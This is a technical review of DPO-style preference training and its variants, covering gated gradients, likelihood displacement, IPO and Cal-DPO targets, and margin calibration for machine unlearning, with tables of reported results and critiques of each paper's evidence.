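Since both gates have a lower limit, the push on a very unlikely response eventually fades as p^(κβ), as it does in DPO-Shift. With the token gate at its limit, β = 0.1 and an unchanged chosen response, the push becomes stronger than DPO's once the rejected response's log-probability has dropped by about 19 nats. With the sequence gate, the drop must reach about 57 nats, which is more than in most training runs.

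*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), had already applied a similar gate to models that process images and text. Its cooling weight is also a sigmoid that multiplies the rejected log-ratio, but the sigmoid's input is the average log-probability per token instead of the probability. The average log-probability has no lower bound, so this weight can get arbitrarily close to zero.

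### What the gate does to likelihoods

*Gradient-Gated DPO* trained Pythia-410M for five passes over about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of conversations, with β = 0.1. It then measured how preference training had changed the log-likelihoods of several kinds of text. In the table, the chosen responses include paraphrases, and the unrelated texts include answers to other prompts and shuffled words. The comparison methods are IPO, whose loss targets a finite margin, and Cal-DPO, which adds a target for each log-ratio. All figures are in nats.

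| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence gate | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gate-DPO, token gate | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 | 8.90 |
| Cal-DPO with sequence gate | +1.51 | −5.64 | −1.04 | 7.15 |

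Under DPO, all three kinds of text became much less likely, while the model's own most likely output gained 5.85 nats, as expected from the squeezing effect. With the sequence gate, the chosen responses gained 1.17 nats and the unrelated texts lost only 1.42, while the margin fell from 14.45 to 8.48.

A smaller margin alone does not explain the improvement. IPO reached the same margin of 8.48, but chosen responses still lost probability, and unrelated texts lost over five times as much as under the sequence gate. Cal-DPO, however, came close to Gate-DPO without any gate. DPO-Shift barely differed from DPO, which suggests that its factor was close to 1. The experiment therefore does not test whether a constant factor of about 0.6 would have worked as well as the token gate.

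The drops in log-probability on unrelated text are harder to interpret, because the average combines shuffled words with sensible alternative answers. A string of shuffled words is already so unlikely that a further drop of 27 nats has no effect on what the model writes, but the same drop on a sensible answer could matter.

The measurements also support the claim that gating prolongs the push on the chosen response. Over the first 4,500 training examples, the average weight on the chosen gradient fell by 43.5% under DPO and by 24.8% with the sequence gate. Gating slowed this decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

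The exact size of these effects is uncertain. In a separate test of different thresholds, which the paper describes as using the same training budget, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 4.84 nats, and the default sequence gate raised it by 3.50 nats. The effects have the same direction in both tests, but DPO's reduction is less than half as large in the second.

In larger models, DPO does not always make chosen responses less likely. On the conversation data, it lowered their log-probability by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 nats in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, DPO without a gate raised it by 1.13 nats in LLaMA-7B. With gating, chosen responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

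Gating sometimes removed nearly all the suppression of the rejected response. With the token gate, the rejected response's log-probability fell by only 0.77 nats in Qwen1.5-7B, compared with 10.45 under DPO, and rose by 0.08 in LLaMA-7B. The paper attributes such increases to the chosen response's gradient, which also raises the probability of similar text. Little negative learning may remain in these cases, so a useful comparison would be supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone for the same number of steps.

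### Have better likelihoods meant better answers?

Models trained with these methods have usually scored somewhat higher than DPO models, but the tests are small and the rankings do not closely match the likelihoods. Bounded-DPO has the best benchmark results. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The IFEval score is the average of four percentage accuracies. DPO+NLL adds the ordinary prediction loss on the chosen response, and DPO-Positive penalises any fall in that response's likelihood.

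| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | – | – |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in every column, and at 0.5 billion parameters it beat DPO at every value of λ tested. But the differences are small. Under IFEval's strictest measure, Bounded-DPO satisfied about 14 more of the 541 prompts than DPO did at each model size. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported each method's best combination of learning rate and number of passes, so chance could account for part of the advantage.

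In the other rows, likelihoods and scores are only loosely connected. In the 100-pass experiment, DPO-Positive kept the model much closer to the reference than DPO+NLL did, with a divergence of 240 compared with 347. But at 7 billion parameters, it scored lower on IFEval than DPO+NLL, and slightly lower than plain DPO.

The evidence on how Gate-DPO affects answers comes from 30 UltraFeedback prompts. Two judge models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, chose which of two responses was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The responses came from gated and ungated versions of four methods, using Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B. Across all 32 comparisons, the gated version's win rate was between 52.0% and 68.7%.

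These comparisons share the same prompts and many of the same responses, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be. With 30 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 9 percentage points. The paper also seems to contain a reporting error. It reports two runs of each comparison, which gives 60 judgements, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 52.0% or 68.7%.

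The judges did not assess fluency, and responses from both DPO and gated models often contained loops. One DPO model, asked to describe the sea from a beach, called it "flat" more than 50 times in a row and still won against a gated model whose answer drifted into 3D modelling software. Of the two gates, the token gate raised the chosen responses' likelihood slightly more on Pythia-410M, but the sequence gate had the higher win rate in 11 of 16 matched comparisons.

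Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested more directly whether a gate needs to adapt to each response. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to describe photographs and averaged the results over five runs. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the CIDEr score to 141.5 and reduced accuracy on two broader benchmarks by 1.0 and 1.3 points.

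The adaptive weight therefore contributed little, although the paper's abstract describes it as the main source of the improvement. Training on very easy rejected captions, which the full method filters out, lowered CIDEr much further, to 137.4. This drop is puzzling if the adaptive weight was still active, because the weight should already have removed most of the gradient from those captions.

### Adding a penalty on a third response

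*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds to the negative gradient instead of weakening it. For each prompt, the reference model writes a response by always choosing the most likely next token. Training then adds a penalty on this response to the DPO loss. The best version uses the SimNPO loss as the penalty. Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, a name other papers use for DPO-Positive.

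The penalty applies only when the current model gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one. In the best setting, the penalty's weight equals the gap between the two log-likelihoods. Each log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so a long chosen response can keep the penalty active even when the model gives each of its tokens a higher probability than the tokens of the rejected response.

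The weight can also become large. If the gap is 50 nats and the penalised response has 400 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.74, the penalty lowers that response's log-likelihood with a coefficient of about 0.17 under the settings Sun selected for Llama 3. The corresponding coefficient for the rejected response in DPO with β = 0.1 starts at 0.05.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline and corrects for length, the method raised the win rate from 41.8% under DPO to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Results varied with the form of the penalty. On the Llama model, using NPO as the penalty gave 43.9%, while the unlikelihood loss gave 41.4%, slightly below DPO without a penalty.

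Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark, so these figures probably overstate the gain. He reports no likelihoods and acknowledges that some of the penalised responses may be acceptable. Still, the result is compatible with the squeezing analysis, because the penalty lowers the probability of text that is very likely under the reference model, not text that is already unlikely.

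## Why can the preferred response lose probability too, and does protecting it help?

The DPO loss falls whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, even if both become less likely. A drop in the chosen response's probability during this training is called likelihood displacement. It is most severe when the two responses are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected one then also lowers that of the chosen one. Developers can usually prevent the drop by changing the loss or removing the most similar pairs, but making the chosen response more likely does not guarantee better answers.

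### How one response drags down the other

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods. A DPO step moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C = ηβσ(−βm). Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small step changes the two log-likelihoods by approximately

Δ log π_θ(y_w|x) = C(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

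Δ log π_θ(y_l|x) = C(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

They call this gradient entanglement, since each change depends on the other response's gradient. The chosen response loses probability when

g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖²

For the chosen response to lose probability, the two gradients must point in similar directions and the rejected one must be longer. Suppose the chosen gradient g_w has length 1, the rejected gradient g_l has length 2, and their dot product is 1.5. The chosen log-likelihood then falls by 0.5C and the rejected one by 2.5C, so the margin grows by 2C. If the lengths are swapped, both responses gain probability, with the chosen log-likelihood rising by 2.5C and the rejected one by 0.5C. When Yuan and colleagues trained on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, both log-likelihoods rose in Mistral 7B and fell in Llama 3 8B.

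A pair can also switch from one pattern to another. Jian and colleagues, who derive the same condition for probabilities, tracked chosen and rejected responses in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The chosen responses gained probability slowly at first, then lost it, as the term ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l changed from positive to negative.

The gradients are similar partly because the two responses share wording. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one differs only in the word "negative". DPO pushes the probability of the shared ending up after "positive" and down after "negative", although the two contexts are almost identical. If the model gives a word in that ending a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", the upward push on its logit is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. To the extent that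 both pushes act on the same weights, the word becomes less likely in the chosen response too. Under an assumption of this kind, Yuan and colleagues prove that the differing word gains probability while the shared words after it lose some, so the chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely when the responses were single words. It became less likely when they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and fell further when the shared ending was longer. But the dot product stayed below the threshold in the runs where the chosen response lost probability. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation is too loose. The data may also have contributed, because the chosen text for a positive tweet is the rejected text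 for a negative one, and the condition ignores such effects between pairs. The experiment therefore supports the link between similarity and the chosen response's loss of probability, but not the exact threshold.

### Preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

Displacement can occur even with short responses and few examples. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. Each response was one token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

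| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

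The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is a poor measure of harm. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but variants such as "yes" gained it, so the answer stayed the same. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

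Their explanation concerns the hidden state, the feature vector that the model multiplies by each token's output vector to get that token's logit. DPO moves the hidden state towards the chosen token's output vector and away from the rejected token's. Suppose the output vectors have a single coordinate that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference between them is +1, so DPO moves the hidden state towards agreement. A step of size 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. Starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The logit margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, as intended, but "Yes" is now over four times as likely as before.

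These results are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' proof that the chosen token always gains probability in the single-token case, because their theorem freezes the hidden state and trains only the output vectors. A step then raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves all the others unchanged, so the chosen token's probability must rise. Training a full model changes both the hidden state and the output vectors, and either change can have the larger effect.

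### A score for finding the harmful pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that depends on the model. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

The CHES score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The full theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, but CHES sets them all to 1 for simplicity. A developer can therefore compute the score without gradients.

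To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. In every model, the higher a group's CHES score, the more severe the displacement. Chosen responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring group and more likely in the lowest. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the two responses and the dot product of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

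CHES partly reflects length. More than 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on this dataset, so a longer rejected response usually has a higher CHES. The main comparison did not include the difference in length as a separate measure, so it is unclear how much CHES adds beyond length.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then studied a case where displacement matters for safety. They tried to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more of them. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from the model and labelled refusals as preferred over other answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them.

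DPO lowered the refusal rate, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The data contained only unsafe requests, so helpfulness was not competing with safety. In most pairs, both responses were refusals, and lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other through entanglement.

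Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. Displacement explains why the chosen answers in those pairs became less likely, but not why the probability went to other harmful answers instead of refusals.

Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the drop back.

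The pairs with low CHES scores mostly contained one refusal and one answer that wasn't a refusal. A developer who already has refusal labels could probably find many of them without CHES. Displacement also disappeared when Razin and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from many different models and had human labels. Pairs sampled from the model being trained can therefore be worse than fixed data from elsewhere if the two responses in a pair are too similar.

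*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding ambiguous pairs, because they can still carry useful local information even when DPO cannot safely optimise them. Its method looks for small changes to the model that raise the preferred response's likelihood and lower the other's, which is stricter than only requiring the margin between them to grow.

### Why a bounded loss does not prevent it

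In the entanglement equations, the sigmoid weight appears only in the factor C, which is always positive. As the margin grows, C shrinks and both responses move more slowly, but the chosen response keeps moving in the same direction. A loss can therefore have a floor and a fading gradient and still make the chosen response less likely. Razin and colleagues developed their theory for every loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and they found similar displacement with IPO, which has a stopping point as well as a floor.

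Preference accuracy, a common measure for monitoring training, can miss a fall in the preferred response's probability. It is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has gained probability relative to the other. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses this measure and notes that the two responses may both have lost probability even in a pair counted as accurate. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to drive both probabilities to zero, and looks for variants that resist this.

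To protect the chosen response without weakening the rejected gradient, a loss can push harder on the chosen side. If a step is η(d_w g_w − d_l g_l), the chosen response gains probability when

g_w · g_l < (d_w/d_l) ‖g_w‖²

In DPO, the ratio d_w/d_l is always 1. In the earlier example, where the dot product is 1.5, any ratio above 1.5 would make the chosen response more likely. But Yuan and colleagues show that the condition for lowering the rejected response's probability becomes stricter as the ratio grows.

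### Adding a likelihood term or a penalty

DPO+NLL adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − α E[log π_θ(y_w|x)]

The name refers to the negative log-likelihood. The added term raises d_w by α and leaves d_l unchanged. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron were trained with a term of this kind.

Cho and colleagues object that the added NLL term can dominate the DPO loss. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. The ratio is 20 at the start of training, when DPO's coefficient is 0.05, and it grows as DPO's sigmoid weight shrinks. In their 100-pass experiment, DPO+NLL drove the chosen responses' probability towards 100%.

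The objection depends on how the code computes the likelihood term. If the code averages over tokens instead of summing, α = 1 gives each token of a 100-token response a coefficient of only 0.01, a fifth of DPO's initial 0.05. The same α can therefore produce almost pure fine-tuning in one codebase and a mild correction in another. Adding a likelihood term also doesn't work in every case. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example where DPO lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses because the model wrongly extrapolates to responses outside the dataset, and DPO with an added likelihood term fails too.

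DPO-Positive applies a correction only when the chosen response drops below its reference likelihood. With R_w and R_l for the log-ratios of the two responses, it replaces DPO's margin with

m = R_w − R_l − λ max(0, −R_w)

While R_w is positive, this loss is the same as DPO. Once R_w is negative, d_w/d_l becomes 1 + λ. With λ = 5, a fall of 1 nat in the chosen log-likelihood raises the loss as much as a fall of 6 nats in the rejected one lowers it.

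The penalty prevents most of the fall in the chosen response's probability but doesn't push it above the reference level. Cho and colleagues saw this in a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. For one prompt, DPO-Positive left the chosen response's probability almost where it started, while responses outside the training pair gained probability. They also point out that the loss still approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, even if the chosen response's probability stays fixed at any positive value. The penalty at a given chosen probability is finite, so a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can always outweigh it.

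### Setting a fixed target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, gives the margin a finite target:

L_IPO = E[(m − 1/(2β))²]

With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats. Training widens smaller margins and narrows larger ones. This addresses DPO's potential to end up putting all its probability on single responses, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes as under-regularisation. If one of two responses wins every comparison, the margin that minimises the loss is infinite for DPO and 5 nats for IPO. If it wins only 75% of the time, the margin is 11 nats for DPO and 2.5 for IPO.

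*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss keeps the ratio of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own. With a target margin of 5 nats, the loss would be zero even if the chosen response lost 20 nats of log-probability and the rejected one lost 25.

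*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target, however much better the preferred response is. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero loss can leave a pair in the wrong order. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 50 nats, reaching a target of 5 nats still leaves the rejected response ahead by 45. The target also depends on the implementation. The widely used TRL library averages log-likelihoods over tokens for IPO, so the same β sets a target difference of 5 nats per token instead of 5 nats in total.

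Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add a target for each response instead of one for their difference:

L = −log σ(R_w − R_l) + (R_w − 1/(2β))² + (R_l + 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's target is for the chosen response to gain 5 nats and the rejected one to lose 5. If the rejected response falls below its target, the last term pulls it back up. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the chosen log-ratio became negative under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO. They also report that Cal-DPO did better than DPO on reasoning benchmarks.

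The squared terms supply nearly all of the gradient at the start of training, when they contribute 10 to the coefficient on each response and the DPO-like term contributes 0.5. Cal-DPO therefore shares IPO's weakness of setting the same target for every pair. Each chosen response should become about 150 times more likely, a gain of 5 nats, however narrowly it was preferred. Some chosen responses cannot gain that much because the reference model already gives them a high probability.

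Xiao and colleagues write that the targets ensure the chosen response ends up above its reference likelihood and the rejected one below its own. This holds if the model can reach both targets, but it isn't guaranteed during training. At the first step, Cal-DPO pushes equally hard on both responses, so entanglement can still lower the chosen one. The loss then corrects for this, as the table shows for β = 0.1, α = 1 and λ = 5.

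| Method | d_w/d_l at the start | d_w/d_l after the chosen response has lost 1 nat and the rejected one 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO+NLL | 21 | 23 |
| DPO-Positive | 1 | 6 |
| IPO | 1 | 1 |
| Cal-DPO | 1 | 2.9 |

### Do more likely chosen responses mean better answers?

Shi, Land and colleagues question the aim of these remedies in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and the 35-billion-parameter Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings of the main hyperparameter for each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

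Neither a higher chosen likelihood nor a larger gap between the chosen and rejected likelihoods reliably improved the win probability. The best results usually came from the middle of the range. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line. Adding a likelihood term to DPO made little difference to the answers when it left the chosen likelihood unchanged, and could make them worse when it raised that likelihood too far.

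Shi and colleagues attribute this to diversity, because as chosen responses lose some probability early in DPO training, the model spreads its predictions over more tokens and its answers improve. Later, the entropy over the ten most likely tokens starts to fall, as expected from the squeezing effect, and the win probability often turns down at about the same time. They suggest using this turning point as a signal to stop training. On two question-answering datasets that test factual recall, scores instead rose with the chosen likelihood.

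These results are correlations across training runs, so they do not isolate the effect of likelihood. Changing β changes both the likelihood and how far the whole model moves. The finding is hard to check because the judge, the smaller model and the test prompts are not public. The printed formula for win probability also seems to have an error, since it gives the competitor's chance of winning.

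The later benchmarks by Cho and colleagues also show no simple relationship between protecting the chosen response and scoring well. DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive both protect the chosen response, and each beat plain DPO on some tests but scored slightly below it on another.

A rising chosen likelihood can be misleading because an unwanted answer may become more likely too. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and trained it with DPO to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the model's most likely answer, which was in neither group, also gained probability.

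Whether a falling likelihood is a problem depends partly on where the chosen response came from. Yuan and colleagues argue that it should not fall when the response is one the model should imitate, such as a human demonstration or the output of a much stronger model. When both responses are samples from a model still in training, the better one may be mediocre, and it is less clear that the model should produce it more often. It also matters how many answers are acceptable. A request for a poem has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has worked well there. With an unsafe request, the probability lost by a refusal can move to a harmful answer, as it did in their experiment.

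## What is lost when the negative gradient fades or is left out?

If the negative gradient fades too early, unwanted text can be easy to recover, or the model can still rank the rejected response in a preference pair above the preferred one. Training only on good responses avoids the collapse that a negative gradient can cause. This lowered performance in some tests, but it beat DPO when the developer reused fixed data many times.

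### Forgetting that is easy to reverse

Further training on a small part of the forgotten material often brings back the rest. Yin and colleagues connect this to the point where unlearning stops. For each answer in the forget set, they find the position where the model is most uncertain and compare the correct token y with its strongest competitor c:

d = log p_y − log p_c = z_y − z_c

This answer margin d is different from the DPO margin and is positive when the correct token is the model's first choice. They averaged d over TOFU's 10% forget set and subtracted the same average for a model retrained without that set.

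Yin and colleagues did this for 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In 41 of the 42 combinations the difference was positive, so the unlearned model still favoured the forgotten answers more than the retrained model did. They call this pattern the margin cliff. The one exception was gradient difference at 8 billion parameters, where the model's general utility had collapsed.

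The size of the difference also predicted relearning, measured as the word overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones after further training. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the smallest models and 0.78 for the largest. Seven variants of NPO add terms such as noise or adversarial perturbations to resist relearning, but keep its fading gradient. Their overlap after further training averaged 0.41, compared with 0.35 for plain NPO.

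A simpler explanation for some of this pattern is that the methods differ in how much they unlearned. Yin and colleagues average four measures of how well a model still reproduces the forgotten answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1 billion parameters, the methods ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. A model that scores 0.89 has hardly unlearned anything, so one would expect it to favour the old answers and relearn them easily. The most uncertain position can also differ between the unlearned and retrained models, so the comparison is not always between the same tokens.

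### The stationarity argument

Most of the methods minimise a forgetting loss plus λ times a retain loss. At a stationary point, the gradients of the two terms cancel. Forget and retain data share wording. In TOFU, 44% of the word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set. The retain loss can therefore keep some forgotten tokens likely. If the forgetting loss is token-saturating, its gradient on those tokens shrinks as their probability falls, until the retain term's gradient can cancel it.

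The theorem assumes that the retain loss keeps the average log-odds of the correct tokens, log[p_y/(1 − p_y)], above some floor. The strongest competitor cannot have a higher probability than 1 − p_y, so d is never below the log-odds. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.2 and its competitor 0.4, d is −0.69 and the log-odds are −1.39. If the floor is higher than the retrained model's average d, the unlearned model's average d must also be higher than the retrained model's.

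The result depends almost entirely on the assumed floor, since the proof uses no other property of the forgetting loss. The retrained model also has a low retain loss, but its answer margin is lower, so fitting the retain data does not by itself require a higher margin.

For token-saturating losses, which include NPO and its variants, SimNPO and JensUn, Yin and colleagues justify the floor by the fading gradient. For gradient difference, RMU, UNDIAL and PDU (a method that treats unlearning as constrained optimisation), they assume the floor directly, because these methods' gradients do not vanish as the token's probability falls. These four methods still ended above the retrained model in 11 of 12 combinations, so saturation cannot be the only cause.

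In 34 of the 42 combinations, the measured log-odds were above the retrained model's answer margin. This confirms the margin cliff in those models without assuming that training had converged, but it does not show that the retain loss caused it.

Training may have ended too early in some cases. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, far fewer facts returned when JensUn had run for twice as many steps. Yin and colleagues argue that more training with the same loss would not help, because a model at a stationary point stays there. JensUn is token-saturating, but that model had evidently not reached a point where more training was useless.

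### Margin calibration

To keep pushing after a token has become unlikely, Yin and colleagues add a loss that depends on the answer margin:

L_MC = (1/κ) log(1 + exp(κ(d − d_target)))

averaged over the tokens of the forgotten answers, with κ = 5. The target d_target is the retrained model's answer margin at the same token. The derivative with respect to d is σ(κ(d − d_target)). It is 0.99 when d is 1 nat above the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.007 when d is 1 nat below. The push therefore depends on the distance to the target and not on the token's probability.

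Since d equals z_y − z_c, the loss lowers the correct token's logit and raises its strongest competitor's logit by the same amount. The loss is therefore effective against a token that is already unlikely, but it can also concentrate probability on the competitor, as in the squeezing effect.

Developers apply margin calibration to a model that has already gone through unlearning. They train it for another 80 short steps on the original loss plus L_MC and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated instructions. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU's 10% task.

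| Original method | Overlap after further training, without calibration | Overlap after further training, with calibration | Utility with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| JensUn | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Average overlap after further training fell from 0.41 to 0.18 over all 14 methods. Calibration reduced this overlap in all 97 comparisons across model sizes, random seeds, forget sets and two benchmarks. Average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11, with the same code used for both measurements.

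Word overlap probably exaggerates the benefit. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests with the same model and task, a model retrained without the data about these authors scored 0.38. If the two papers compute overlap in the same way, the uncalibrated models' 0.41 is only slightly above that score, while the calibrated models' 0.18 is far below it. Some of the reduction may therefore come from losing the ability to write ordinary answers about authors.

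Other measurements suggest overshooting. After calibration, the average answer margin was 30.8 nats below the retrained model's. L_MC has almost no gradient that far below its target, so updates on other tokens probably caused the excess through shared weights. Membership inference attacks could still identify the forgotten text about as well as before, because its likelihood was now unusually low. Only two of the 14 calibrated models passed the forget-quality threshold, although none had before calibration.

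In larger models, the damage was mostly limited to TOFU. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 14 calibrated models scored within 3 percentage points of their uncalibrated versions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At 1 billion, three scored close to random guessing. In an ablation, the penalty on unrelated instructions raised utility from 0.09 to 0.15, with similar resistance to relearning.

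Yin and colleagues also tested a version for developers who have no retrained model. It takes its targets from the original model, which leaves L_MC largely inactive, and replaces the penalty on unrelated instructions with a loss that protects the retain set. After further training, the average overlap was only 0.02 higher than in the main version, but utility fell to 0.07. If the method protects almost as well with L_MC largely inactive, another part of the extra training must provide much of the protection. The experiments show that models can become harder to retrain on forgotten material, but not that a non-saturating loss is the reason.

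### When DPO stops before correcting the ranking

DPO's weight can also fade while the model still favours the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats, and the trained model still favours it by 1. The margin relative to the reference model is already 2, so the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 even though the ranking is still wrong.

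Premature fading is a serious obstacle only when βg is large, where g is the rejected response's initial lead in nats. When the two responses become equally likely, DPO's weight is σ(−βg). With β = 0.1, this is 0.38 for a lead of 5 nats but 0.007 for a lead of 50. With β = 0.01, it is still 0.38 for a lead of 50 nats.

The remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), ignores the reference model on pairs that it ranks wrongly. If Δ_θ is the chosen response's log-likelihood minus the rejected one's under the trained model, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference model, HyPO replaces DPO's margin with

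m = Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)

HyPO is the same as DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 50 nats, HyPO's gradient weight at β = 0.1 starts at 0.993 and is still 0.5 when the policy finds the two responses equally likely.

Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO and DPO on Llama 3 8B with the same starting model, data and settings. The HyPO model gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in 60.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model rated HyPO's answers better in 55.9% of direct comparisons.

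In the main results, HyPO improved benchmark scores by an average of 41% relative to DPO, but these runs also used a stronger reference model, already trained on preferences, and subtracted a constant 10 nats from the margin, which delays fading on every pair. For two Llama 3 8B models, the average AlpacaEval win rate was 32.1% with DPO, 36.8% with the new margin alone and 41.0% with all three changes. The new margin therefore accounts for about half of the gain.

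HyPO's criterion for a correct ranking is also debatable, because it compares total log-likelihoods, which tend to be lower for longer responses. HyPO can therefore keep training on a pair even when the model does not really prefer the worse answer.

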